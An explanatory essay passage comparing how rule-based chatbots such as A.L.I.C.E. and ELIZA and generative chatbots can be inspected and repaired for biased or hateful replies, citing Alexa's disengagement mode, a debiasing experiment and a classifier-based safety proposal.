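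Rules are also easier to inspect. At ten seconds per rule, one person could read all of A.L.I.C.E.'s rules in about 56 hours, or quickly search them for every mention of women. Nobody can read a corpus of several trillion tokens, and a neural model's parameters are not readable. But someone who read every rule would still miss biased replies that arise only when a rule combines with a user's words, as in the example about immigrants. Finding those replies requires testing, as it does for a generative chatbot.

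Repairing a rule can be very quick once someone has found a bad reply. Amazon said it gave Alexa a "disengagement mode" in 2017, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa’s responses*. Alexa then answered sexually explicit questions with one of two fixed replies, such as "I'm not going to respond to that". The Next Web's *Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down* (2018) welcomed the change but proposed that Alexa refuse to serve harassers altogether. Amazon could apply either policy to every user as soon as it changed the software.

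Henderson and colleagues had much less success reducing gender bias in a small language model. They trained one model with ordinary word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a second with vectors that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. After the names of stereotypically male professions, 75.45% of the first model's gendered words were male, compared with 74.37% of the second's.

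Rule-based chatbots are hard to repair because each new wording may need another rule. A developer could add a rule that makes the chatbot object whenever a user's message matches (0 ARE STUPID). The rule would cover every group, but the chatbot would also object to "My shoelaces are stupid" and miss "Women aren't very bright". Training a generative chatbot on examples of good replies is less predictable, but it can also improve replies to wordings that nobody thought of.

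Dinan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A classifier would detect hateful messages, and the chatbot would answer them with a reply that experts had written in advance. People could inspect and edit that reply as easily as one of ELIZA's. However, the chatbot would use it only when the classifier recognised a message as hateful, and the most sensitive tool the researchers tested missed half of the unsafe messages.
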